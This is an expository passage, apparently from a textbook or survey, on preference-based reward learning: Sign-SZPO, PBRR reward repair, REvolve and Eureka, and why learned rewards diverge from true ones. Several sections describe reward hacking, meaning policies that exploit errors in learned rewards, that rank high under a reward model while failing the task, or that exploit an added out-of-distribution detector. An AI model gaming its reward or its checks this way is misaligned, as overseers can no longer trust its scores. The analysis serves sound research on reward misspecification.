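### Stepping on the sign alone

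In *Sign-SZPO* (2026), Zhang and Ying avoid the link function by asking only which policy is better, not by how much. One update of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a vector v with one random number, from a standard normal distribution, for each parameter.
2. Form the perturbed policy, θ′ = θ + μv.
3. Run the current policy D times and the perturbed policy D times, and ask a judge which batch has the higher average return. Record o = 1 if the perturbed policy's batch wins and o = 0 if it loses.
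4. Repeat step 3 with new batches until there are N answers.
5. Set ĝ = sign(Σ(oₙ − ½)) · v. This is v if most answers favoured the perturbed policy and −v if most favoured the current one.
6. Update θ ← θ + αĝ.

To see why ĝ points uphill, write V(θ) for the expected return and ∇V for its gradient. For a small perturbation, the change in return is approximately

V(θ′) − V(θ) ≈ μ⟨∇V, v⟩

where ⟨∇V, v⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the majority is right, the sign in step 5 is the sign of this product, and so

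⟨∇V, ĝ⟩ = |⟨∇V, v⟩|

which is never negative. Its average over random draws is √(2/π) · ‖∇V‖, or about 0.8 times the size of the gradient.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the gradient is (3, 4). If v is (1, −0.5), its dot product with the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the perturbed policy is better and the update moves along v. If v is (−1, 0.5), the product is −1, so the perturbed policy is worse and the update moves along −v, which is again (1, −0.5). Either way the return rises, even though the second parameter goes down when it should go up. Over many draws, the movements perpendicular to the gradient cancel, and the average step points along the gradient.

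With many parameters, most of each step is perpendicular to the gradient. For a network of 6,000 parameters, v has a length of about 77, but its component along the gradient has a length of only about 0.8. If the majority vote is wrong, the step goes downhill. If the majority is right with probability q in every direction, the expected progress is 2q − 1 times the expected progress with perfect votes.

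The sign also discards the size of the difference, so a chance win moves the policy as far as a large improvement does. Cho and Han encountered the same problem with populations of two. Zhang and Ying address it in their theory by shrinking the learning rate over time.

### The convergence bound

Suppose the search makes T updates and uses the best perturbation size μ. Zhang and Ying prove that the expected size of the gradient, at an update picked at random with more weight on early ones, is at most of the order of

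√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^¼) + √ε_D )

leaving out logarithmic factors. A small gradient means that no slight change to the parameters would help much. The policy may still be far from the best one overall.

The factor √d multiplies the rest of the bound, so quadrupling the number of policy parameters doubles the bound. The first term in the brackets is the usual one for search without gradients, and halving it takes four times as many updates.

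The second term comes from voting with a limited number of comparisons, and halving it requires sixteen times as many answers per update. The term also depends on σ′(0), the slope of the link function where two batches are equally good. A steep slope means judges notice small differences. For the standard Bradley-Terry model, the slope is ¼.

The last term contains ε_D, the distinguishability, which is roughly the gap in expected return above which the better policy is sure to win most batch comparisons. Below that gap, the worse policy may win most of them, and a larger vote then makes choosing the worse policy more likely.

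Zhang and Ying illustrate this with two policies. The first always earns 1. The second sometimes takes a safe 2 and otherwise gambles, with a 20 per cent chance of 5 and an 80 per cent chance of nothing. If the second policy takes the safe option a quarter of the time, it averages 1.25 but earns nothing in 60 per cent of episodes, so a judge who always picks the higher return prefers it only 40 per cent of the time. If the judge compares average returns over batches of three episodes, the second policy wins 51 per cent of comparisons.

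In general, ε_D shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If returns range from 0 to 1,000, H/√D is 100 with batches of 100 trajectories and 10 with batches of 10,000. If the link is linear over the whole range of returns, ε_D is zero even with single trajectories, because the preference rate depends only on the difference in means.

Batches also let Sign-SZPO avoid the problem in the example from Wang and colleagues. With single trajectories, the gamble beats outcome B 50.5 per cent of the time under either link, so a large vote would choose the gamble even where it is the worse option. With large batches, judges compare averages, and these show which option is better.

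The perturbation size μ has to be a compromise, because the linear approximation fails if μ is large and judges cannot tell the two policies apart if it is small. With that compromise, setting each term of Sign-SZPO's bound to a target ε gives a total number of comparisons that grows as d³H/ε⁶. ZPG's bound, rewritten for the size of the gradient instead of its square, is d⁸H³/ε¹⁰. But each Sign-SZPO comparison would then involve batches whose size grows as d²H²/ε⁴, far too large for anyone to watch.

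### How many answers a majority needs

Suppose judges prefer the better policy's batch 55 per cent of the time. With N independent answers, the chance that the majority is right is approximately

Φ( 0.05 · √N / √(0.55 × 0.45) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 95 per cent certainty the expression in brackets has to reach 1.645, so N = (1.645 × 0.497/0.05)², or about 270.

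| Answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 271 | 95% |
| 541 | 99% |

The number of answers needed to identify the better of two policies grows with the inverse square of its lead in judges' preferences. If judges prefer the better policy only 51 per cent of the time, identifying it with 95 per cent certainty takes about 6,800 answers. Small perturbations produce small leads, so this will be common.

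A run of 1,000 updates with 271 answers each needs 271,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took about four seconds per answer on very short clips. At that speed, the answers would take about 300 hours of work. Judging whole episodes would take much longer.

Spreading the answers over many updates may be better than using them to make each vote reliable. One update with 271 answers makes 90 per cent of the progress of a perfect vote. The same answers could be used for 271 updates with one answer each. If each of these steps is shorter by a factor of √271, or about 16.5, the random sideways movement adds up to the same distance as before. Each step makes only 10 per cent of the progress of a perfect step of the same length, but together they make 271 × 0.10/16.5, or about 1.6 times the progress of one perfect full-length step. Wang and Lu's results with CMA-ES also favoured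 more updates over more accurate ones.

### Simulated robots and simulated judges

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the policies were networks with about 6,000 parameters. Every method started from a policy trained to imitate 30 expert trajectories and updated it 1,000 times.

Both N and D were 1, so each update used a single pair of trajectories. But 101 simulated judges compared every pair, giving 101,000 answers per run. The judges used a logistic link in one version and a linear link in the other. With a 100-point difference on HalfCheetah, the better trajectory got 57 per cent of the votes under the logistic link and 55 per cent under the linear one.

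The methods that needed a link function always assumed the logistic one. These are the average true returns of the final policies over 50 random seeds:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
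| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The evolution strategy kept whichever of two policies the judges preferred. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the link function it assumed was correct. With linear judges, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each.

Zhang and Ying conclude that a mismatched link can substantially hurt performance. That is plausible for ZPG, but the linear judges were also less sensitive to small differences, so the link's shape was not the only difference between the two versions. The evolution strategy, which assumes no link, still lost 415 points on Hopper.

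Even with the wrong link, ZPG did far better than the methods not based on perturbations. The wrong link distorts only the length of each step, not its direction. Near an even vote, the logistic conversion is almost a straight line, so the distortion is mostly a constant factor that tuning can correct for. At a 90 per cent share, the conversion gives a difference of 2.2, where a straight line would give 1.6.

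The reward model did very badly. Policies trained on it became worse than the imitation policy they started from, even as their predicted return rose. But the researchers fitted the model before PPO began and did not refit it. Collecting labels only at the start had already failed in Pong, while Christiano and colleagues refitted their models regularly and did well on robot tasks that included Hopper. The new results are therefore good evidence against using a frozen reward model, but weak evidence against reward models in general. The researchers also didn't run a search on the true return, so the results don't show how much performance was lost by using the learned model instead.

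The successful runs also departed from the theory. They used single trajectories, which Zhang and Ying think was enough because these simulators are nearly deterministic, and they passed the step directions through AdamW, a standard optimiser that averages over recent steps. In a further test on CartPole, the return rose faster when each update used up to 64 pairs of trajectories, but those runs also used up to 64 times as many comparisons.

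### Fresh comparisons or a reusable model

Sign-SZPO stores no learned reward, so the policy cannot drift toward behaviour that an outdated reward model scores too highly. However, if most of the judges share a mistaken preference, the majority vote will still reflect it, and adding judges will not correct it.

Without a reward model, each answer is also much less useful. An answer about θ and θ + μv concerns one direction from one point, and the next update needs new trajectories and new answers. Zhang and Ying acknowledge the burden of collecting new answers and suggest reusing old ones through momentum or replacing people with an AI judge. An AI judge would reduce that burden, but it is another learned substitute that the search could exploit.

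The theory also assumes that judges compare two batches of whole episodes by their average return, which is hard to do. Akrour and colleagues found that even single long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. Zhang and Ying accept that people may only manage small batches, but small batches leave ε_D large. A person who judges a batch by the best or worst episode they remember would violate the assumption altogether.

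Wang and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about learning rewards. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from preferences needs no more trajectories than ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a limited number of comparisons. Their method places an interface between an ordinary learning algorithm and the judges:

1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
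2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions in the set nearly agree on it. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, judges compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times. The interface converts the result into a reward through the link function and removes the functions that no longer fit.

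The number of comparisons grows as k²/(α²g²), where k measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. This count does not grow with the number of trajectories. Wang and colleagues reject asking judges about every trajectory because the judges' workload would grow with the length of training, and training would have to stop for their answers. Both objections apply to Sign-SZPO.

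The result assumes that the link function is known and never becomes flat, and that the set of candidates includes the true reward. With an unscaled Bradley-Terry link and returns between 0 and 20, the smallest slope, α, is about two billionths, and 1/α² exceeds 10¹⁷. If judges compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the slope stays near 0.2 or above and 1/α² is at most about 26. The theorem therefore guarantees a small overhead only when the judges are uncertain enough for their disagreement to be informative. If a judge always picks the better outcome, those choices don't show whether a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is preferable to the middle one.

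These assumptions also fail for most reward models used in practice. Gao and colleagues' proxies were often much smaller than the gold model, so they probably could not represent the true reward. A neural reward model also keeps only one function, or a few in an ensemble, rather than every function that fits the answers. It can return a confident score for an unfamiliar trajectory where the interface would have queried the judges.

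## Correcting a written reward with human comparisons

Most of the methods so far assume a designer who can judge behaviour but cannot write down what she wants, though she can usually write down part of it. A traffic engineer, for example, knows that speed matters, even if rewarding speed alone leads to strange driving. Two experiments keep a written reward and use human comparisons to improve it. In preference-based reward repair (PBRR), a person writes the reward and a neural network learns to correct it. In REvolve, a language model writes many rewards as short programs, and people compare the results to determine which programs are kept.

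### Adding a correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, leave the written reward as it is and add a learned term:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state after the action, and the correction g is zero before the first comparisons arrive. If the written reward is right about most transitions, g has less to learn than a complete reward model would.

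A comparison that contradicts the written reward can be fitted in more than one way. Suppose a policy chooses among four options:

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The policy picks A, a reference policy picks C, and the judge prefers C. The correction could raise C above 10, in which case the next policy would copy the reference. It could also lower A below 3, and then the next policy would pick B, the best option. PBRR changes the loss to favour lowering:

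loss = preference loss + λ · L⁺ + λ · L⁻

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the corrected reward. Two penalties, L⁺ and L⁻, limit g(τ), the sum of the corrections along a trajectory. L⁺ averages g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, which discourages any correction there. For the remaining pairs, L⁻ penalises g² only on the preferred trajectory, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one. The weight λ is 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so both penalties weaken as the data grow. Because they limit only the sum, a rise on one step can still offset a cut on another.

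The design suits written rewards that overrate bad behaviour, but it can fail when they underrate good behaviour. If D's true reward were 12, the policy would still move from A to B, and the judge would prefer B to C. The written reward also ranks B above C, so the correction stops changing and the policy never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that judges never err and several other assumptions hold. It can still be much worse than the best policy, as in the example above. A stronger guarantee covers a version that sometimes compares other, more informative policies. The researchers tested that version only on three small, randomly generated problems and left it out of their main experiments.

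In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current corrected reward, then runs it and a reference policy k times each. The judge compares every run of one with every run of the other, which gives k² comparisons. The judge can see from the reference runs what the current policy could have done differently. The reference policy does not have to perform well. When the researchers replaced their reference policies with randomly initialised ones, the results hardly changed.

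### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

The main tests used three simulators whose written rewards were already known to produce bad policies:

| Environment | What the written reward leads to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Self-driving cars block a motorway on-ramp to keep the average speed high | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low, because the reward omits their political cost | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
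| Glucose | An insulin controller saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled the true return so that the reference policy scores 0 and PPO trained on the true reward scores 1. One minus a policy's score is therefore its performance gap, as a fraction of the improvement over the reference policy from training on the true reward.

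The main baseline learned a reward from scratch, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, but with five networks instead of three. The researchers also gave it runs of the reference policy to make it stronger. After two rounds, PBRR had a much higher true return than this baseline in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and about the same in traffic. PBRR used 722 comparisons in those two rounds in traffic, 3,042 in glucose and 12,482 in the pandemic task.

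PBRR also finished level with or ahead of every other baseline, including a second method that learned from scratch while staying close to the reference policy, and residual reward modelling, which learns an additive correction with the ordinary loss. With nine random seeds, PBRR's lead over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic. The baselines' true returns often rose and fell from round to round, so a designer who could not measure the true return would not know when to stop.

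A fourth, much simpler task explains some of these failures. An agent on a grid has to water tomatoes by visiting them, but the written reward also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Judges preferred runs that visited more tomatoes. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model learned from scratch reflected this preference by rewarding every step on a tomato, so the agent stayed on one. Residual reward modelling used only comparisons between runs of its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. The best of those runs passed a few more tomatoes on the way, so the model learned to reward visits to those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the other half of the grid.

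In all four tasks, PBRR's true return was lower and less stable with the ordinary preference loss than with the altered one. On the grid, the ordinary loss also led PBRR to imitate the reference policy, as in the example with option C. Removing only one of the two penalties did less harm. It lowered the return in the pandemic task, where removing L⁺ had the larger effect, and in the glucose task, where removing L⁻ did. The choice of comparisons also mattered, since residual reward modelling needed more data than PBRR even with the altered loss, except, again, in the traffic task.

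All the labels were synthetic, and it would be hard to collect as many from people. One round of the pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons, which would take 104 hours at a minute each. However, those comparisons involve only 158 runs, which a consistent judge could sort with about a thousand comparisons.

The simulated judge also weighted steps oddly in the glucose task. It used a discount factor of 0.99 per step on segments of 1,920 steps, so the first 460 or so carried 99 per cent of the weight, although a doctor would surely care about the rest. In the grid task, noisier judgements lowered PBRR's return. The researchers halved the judge's sensitivity to differences in return, which reduced its accuracy to 75 per cent on a pair it had previously labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time.

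### Evolving reward programs

REvolve follows *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) in using a language model to write reward functions. *Eureka* gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, without its reward, and asked for 16 reward functions. It trained a policy on each and scored the policy with a fitness function, a written measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward and a record of how that reward's components had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 variations. Five rounds and five restarts produced 400 reward functions per task. The best ones outperformed rewards written by experts on 83 per cent of 29 robot tasks.

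Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object that anyone who can write a good fitness function could just as easily write a good reward. This goes too far, since a fitness function only has to recognise success, such as an open door, while a reward has to guide a policy that has never touched the handle. The objection is fairer for driving, where success is harder to define. They replaced the fitness function with people:

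1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a program trains a policy on each.
2. Ten people each compare 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long. They also tick boxes for what was good or needs improvement.
3. A rating system turns the comparisons into a fitness score for each policy.
4. A reward joins one of 13 groups if its policy's fitness is at least the group's average.
5. GPT-4 writes the next generation. It either changes one component of a surviving reward or combines components from two, and it sees the ticked comments on each.

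Seven generations required 1,400 human judgements. In one case, the judges marked the steering as not smooth enough. GPT-4 then squared the measure of steering variation in the reward, with the explanation that this would penalise swerves more and small adjustments less.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1,500, and the expected result for policy A against policy B is

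E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

where σ is a policy's rating. The winner gains 32 times the difference between 1 and its expected result, so it gains 16 points if the two ratings were equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, with 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. Hazra and colleagues emphasise that REvolve needs no reward model. The price, as with PB-EDPS and Sign-SZPO, is that each new policy needs its own comparisons. With 200 judgements per generation, a new policy takes part in at most about 25 on average.

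### Driving, running and opening a door

The tasks were driving a simulated car, running with a simulated humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. Judges who had not taken part in the search compared the final policies. The version of Eureka with human feedback received the same kind of judgements as REvolve but kept only the best reward from each generation. The last two columns give the best score on a hand-written fitness function. This score is the average speed for the humanoid and has a maximum of 1 for the other tasks.

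| Task | Elo: REvolve | Elo: Eureka | Elo: expert's reward | Fitness: REvolve | Fitness: REvolve without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,575 | 1,499 | 1,397 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid | 1,586 | 1,557 | 1,407 | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Robot hand | 1,594 | 1,522 | 1,415 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Taken literally, the ratings mean judges would prefer REvolve to Eureka 61 per cent of the time in driving, 54 per cent for the humanoid and 60 per cent for the hand. The real margins could be larger if the ratings had not moved far enough from 1,500. Each search ran with only two random seeds, so the humanoid result in particular may be due to chance. In a separate driving test, combining two rewards worked better than changing one, and using both operations worked best. Eureka changes only one reward at a time, which may explain part of REvolve's lead.

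The version without people searched directly on the hand-written fitness function but still scored lower on it than the version with people. If that function counts as the true return, the performance gap is negative in all three tasks. However, people gave GPT-4 comments on what to fix as well as comparisons, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

Hazra and colleagues argue that readable programs suit safety-critical uses better than a neural reward model, and their best programs do reward a close reading. The one for driving includes the speed term

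2 / (1 + exp(2 · score))

where the score is 1 at the ideal speed and −1 outside the target range. As printed, the term is worth 0.24 at the ideal speed and 1.76 outside the range, so its sign appears to be wrong. Because the program caps the total reward at 1, a car that drives too slowly at 7 metres per second earns the maximum anywhere on the road, as long as it hits nothing. The best program for the robot hand has a similar error and penalises the hand slightly for approaching the door handle. Either the printed programs differ from the ones that ran, or the search kept rewards that trained good policies despite these terms. Judges who watch only videos would have no way to notice.

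### What is written and what is judged

In PBRR, the written reward supplies information about the goal that would otherwise have to come from the comparisons. PBRR did not reach a near-optimal policy on the tomato grid when it started from a random neural network instead of a written reward. In REvolve, GPT-4's general knowledge supplies this information. People choose among its proposals, so a poor proposal wastes a training run rather than leading to a bad final policy.

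The two methods therefore differ in how they use policy training and human comparisons. PBRR trains one policy per round and fits the correction to hundreds or thousands of comparisons, reusing all those from earlier rounds. In each generation, REvolve trains 16 policies and uses 200 human judgements. A generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, and a full search took 5,600 GPU-hours. Judging took much less time, roughly 14 hours of viewing if both clips of a pair play side by side.

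Hazra and colleagues claim that learning a reward model would take vastly more data, citing a video dataset with 650,000 clips. But Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward on simulated robots with 700 comparisons, so it is not obvious that REvolve, with 1,400 judgements, needed less data than a learned reward model would. Christiano's network took the robot's state as input instead of video, though, and REvolve's clips were longer and its driving task more complex.

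### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A good policy at the end of a run does not prove that the final reward is good. The policy may have learned from a series of earlier rewards, each corrected with fresh labels as its behaviour changed. By the end, the reward only has to keep a skilled policy from getting worse. A new policy trained on the final reward alone may fail because it has to learn the whole task, starting with clumsy behaviour that may be rare in the comparisons. It may also reach states the first policy never visited. Ibarz and colleagues found such failures in three Atari games but did not study what makes them more likely.

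*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of policy trained on rewards learned from synthetic labels. The sampler trains alongside the reward, while a relearner trains from scratch on the frozen reward. On HalfCheetah, every run used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the sampler's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer sampler training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse, on average over 50 relearners per setting.

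The likely reason is that, with longer training, the comparisons covered too little of the sampler's early learning. Each round collected 40 comparisons. With 1 million steps in total, the sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the comparisons captured its gradual improvement. With 8 million, it trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, and soon nearly all the clips showed fast running. The reward model then gave little guidance on how an untrained policy should improve. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and longer training had no such effect in a small grid world.

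A different grid world shows how a new policy can fail. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler spent most of its time there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room, where single reward networks sometimes predicted higher rewards than anywhere in the inner room. With single networks, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. Averaging five networks lowered the mistakenly high predictions, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about equally with one network or five, so the usual practice of evaluating only the sampler would not have revealed the benefit.

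*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem more generally: a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far from the best, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the policy meets.

PBRR did fairly well on this test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies with different random seeds on the repaired rewards, and the policies came close to the best achievable true return in traffic, the pandemic task and glucose. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, the true return held steady or improved in traffic and the pandemic task. In glucose it eventually fell, the same overoptimisation that language models show. The researchers advise training new policies for only as many steps as the repair used. This advice is sensible, but it means the repaired glucose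 reward is reliable only under limited optimisation.

PBRR has two advantages here. It already trains a new policy in every round, on a reward that stays fixed during training, so the judge sees how a policy newly trained on that reward behaves. It also keeps adding runs of the reference policy, which probably prevents the comparisons from covering only skilled behaviour. However, its policies in these three tasks normally start with the reference policy's weights. If the retrained ones did too, they had less to learn than McKinney and colleagues' relearners.

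Eureka's published scores also come from retraining, with five new PPO runs on each final reward. For each run, Ma and colleagues took the highest fitness among ten checkpoints, so a late decline like the one in glucose would not have lowered the score. They also note that a reward may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, or with different settings of the same one. Their new runs did not test this risk because they used the same algorithm and settings for every reward.

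In a harder test, Hazra and colleagues used the finished driving rewards to train new policies in two unfamiliar settings. In a new landscape with similar traffic, REvolve's reward led to a fitness of 0.86, against 0.73 for Eureka's and 0.95 for a human driver. In heavier traffic, the scores were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.75. These scores understate the gap between REvolve and the human driver, who completed all 1,000 steps in heavier traffic, while the car trained on REvolve's reward lasted 135 on average. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, in which case a better reward might not have helped.

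## Why learned and true returns come apart

A learned reward that has produced one good policy can produce a bad one when it is used to train again, as the retraining tests showed, even if it fits its comparisons well. Several mechanisms can cause this, and each needs a different test. Most can be shown in examples small enough to work by hand.

### Selection on error

Suppose a search draws 100 candidates whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and a reward model scores each one with an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The candidate with the highest score has an expected score of 3.55 but an expected true value of only 1.77. Selecting by true value would give an expected 2.51. Half the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of a high score is error.

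The same thing happens with an evolution strategy, which selects less strongly. If the search keeps three of seven offspring as parents, their average true value is 0.58 when it selects on the score and 0.82 when it selects on true value. Selecting on the score therefore again achieves 71 per cent of the available gain.

Noisy rollouts also inflate the winner's score within one generation. Scoring the winner again distinguishes this error from one made by the reward model. The second score averages 1.77 if a lucky rollout caused the error, but is as high as the first if the reward model caused it.

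The difference between the effects of rollout noise and reward model error grows over many generations. If a policy has one parameter x and a true return of 10 − x², rollout noise pushes the search left as often as right, so it still settles near x = 0. If the noise is replaced with a reward model whose error is always 4x, the search climbs 10 − x² + 4x, settles at x = 2 and earns a true return of 6. Every generation selects for the same error, and extra rollouts don't remove it. Averaging four reward models would raise the best-of-100 figure from 1.77 to 2.24 if their errors were independent, but would leave it unchanged if their errors were identical.

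### Errors that cancel the whole gain

Independent normal errors slow a search but don't reverse its gains, because the winner's expected true value keeps rising with the number of candidates. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, can erase those gains. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if independent errors have a much heavier tail than the true values, selecting ever higher scores eventually brings the average true value of the selected candidates back to the average for all candidates. This happens because nearly every extreme score then belongs to an ordinary candidate with an extreme error.

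A KL penalty doesn't rule out a policy scoring higher on the learned reward without improving. Suppose a language model gives a worthless answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores that answer at 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average score, even if the policy's other answers don't improve, and the KL divergence is only 0.006. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

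The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to behave this way. Starling 7B, one of these models, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist.

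If errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value, and they give an example in which the error still averages zero at every true value. In the example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores candidates perfectly unless their true values are between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Candidates that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but the average falls to 0.34 for those that score above 3, because most of them are mediocre candidates with a large positive error.

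(Still stricter selection slowly raises the average towards 1, the top of the badly scored range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the problem that Fluri and colleagues describe, in which optimisation changes the situations a policy meets. A task with three actions is enough to show how much it matters:

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
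|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 2 |

On the data, the learned reward has a mean error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward, and it ranks 98 per cent of random pairs correctly, excluding pairs whose true rewards are equal. But the policy that maximises it always chooses C and earns no true reward. On that policy's behaviour, the mean error is 2, a hundred times larger.

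How quickly a search reaches C depends on the method. With best-of-n sampling from the data distribution, the expected true reward rises to 0.93 at six samples and falls to 0.37 at a hundred, by which point the samples probably include C. A policy gradient takes much longer, because it changes each action's score in proportion to its current probability. With exact gradients, a separate score for each action and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of A passes 0.9 within about 80 updates and stays there for more than 3,000, so a check of the policy at almost any point before C takes over would find nothing wrong. When C does take over, the true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 70 updates.

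Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this delay in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable under the initial policy, training on either with policy gradients produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. For the guarantee to last longer, the outputs must be exponentially rarer. Errors on rare outputs may therefore do little harm in a short policy gradient run, even though they would matter a great deal in best-of-n with thousands of samples.

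One can isolate distribution shift in a larger task by measuring a learned reward's error both on the states in its training data and on the states that the optimised policy visits. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* using EPIC, a measure of how far two reward functions differ over a chosen set of states and actions. Rewards fitted to noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean preferences on the training data, but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning.

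The remedy is fresh labels, which the reward model behind the endless Pong rallies never received.

### Causal confusion

Where distribution shift makes a learned reward go wrong, the reward often depends on a feature that accompanied good behaviour in the comparisons but did not make it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so collecting the coin and running right look like the same goal.

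Tien and colleagues studied this on three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They fitted each reward to 52,326 synthetic comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
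|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward, so poor optimisation cannot explain these failures. In feeding, for example, the policy with a 60 per cent success rate scored 277, while the policy with a 99 per cent success rate scored 124.

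In most training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller position coordinate meant a smaller distance to the mouth. The reward model therefore learned to give smaller coordinates a higher reward. That is correct until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the coordinate keeps falling as the spoon moves past it and behind the head, so the learned reward keeps rising. In Reacher, high joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data, so the reward model gave speed a very small weight. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds absent from the comparisons, where even that small weight produced a very large score.

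A designer can't always fix causal confusion by deleting irrelevant inputs. In Reacher, performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward. In the feeding task, removing the misleading coordinate didn't help, because it was also needed to calculate the true distance.

Hiding a relevant input from the reward model did even more damage. When the reward model could not observe the food on the spoon, the feeding policy succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when it could. A policy trained on the true reward without observing the food still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the failure came from the reward model, which relied instead on joint angles and other irrelevant features.

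More data and larger reward models did not fix the failure on itch scratching. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had scratched successfully, which supplies much of what the reward model was meant to learn. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, which they detected with a second learned network. The policy exploited that network as well, and performance got worse.

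### What equal-length clips leave open

Some information about the reward is missing from the comparisons however many there are. The CartPole example showed that a constant c added to every step's reward cancels between clips of equal length. For clips with T₁ and T₂ steps, the difference in return becomes

R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂) + c(T₁ − T₂)

Judges who compare only 25-step clips therefore provide no evidence about c, and its value depends on accidents such as the network's initial weights.

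A negative constant made it best to end the episode by dropping the pole, but a positive one can make it best to prolong an episode that should end quickly. For example, a robot that loses 0.1 per step until it reaches a door should hurry. With c = 0.2, it gains 0.1 per step instead, so the best policy under the learned reward never reaches the door.

A few comparisons between whole episodes would expose the error. A robot that arrives in 10 steps has a true return of −1, and one that takes 25 steps has a true return of −2.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the faster robot 82 per cent of the time, but the reward with c = 0.2 predicts 18 per cent.

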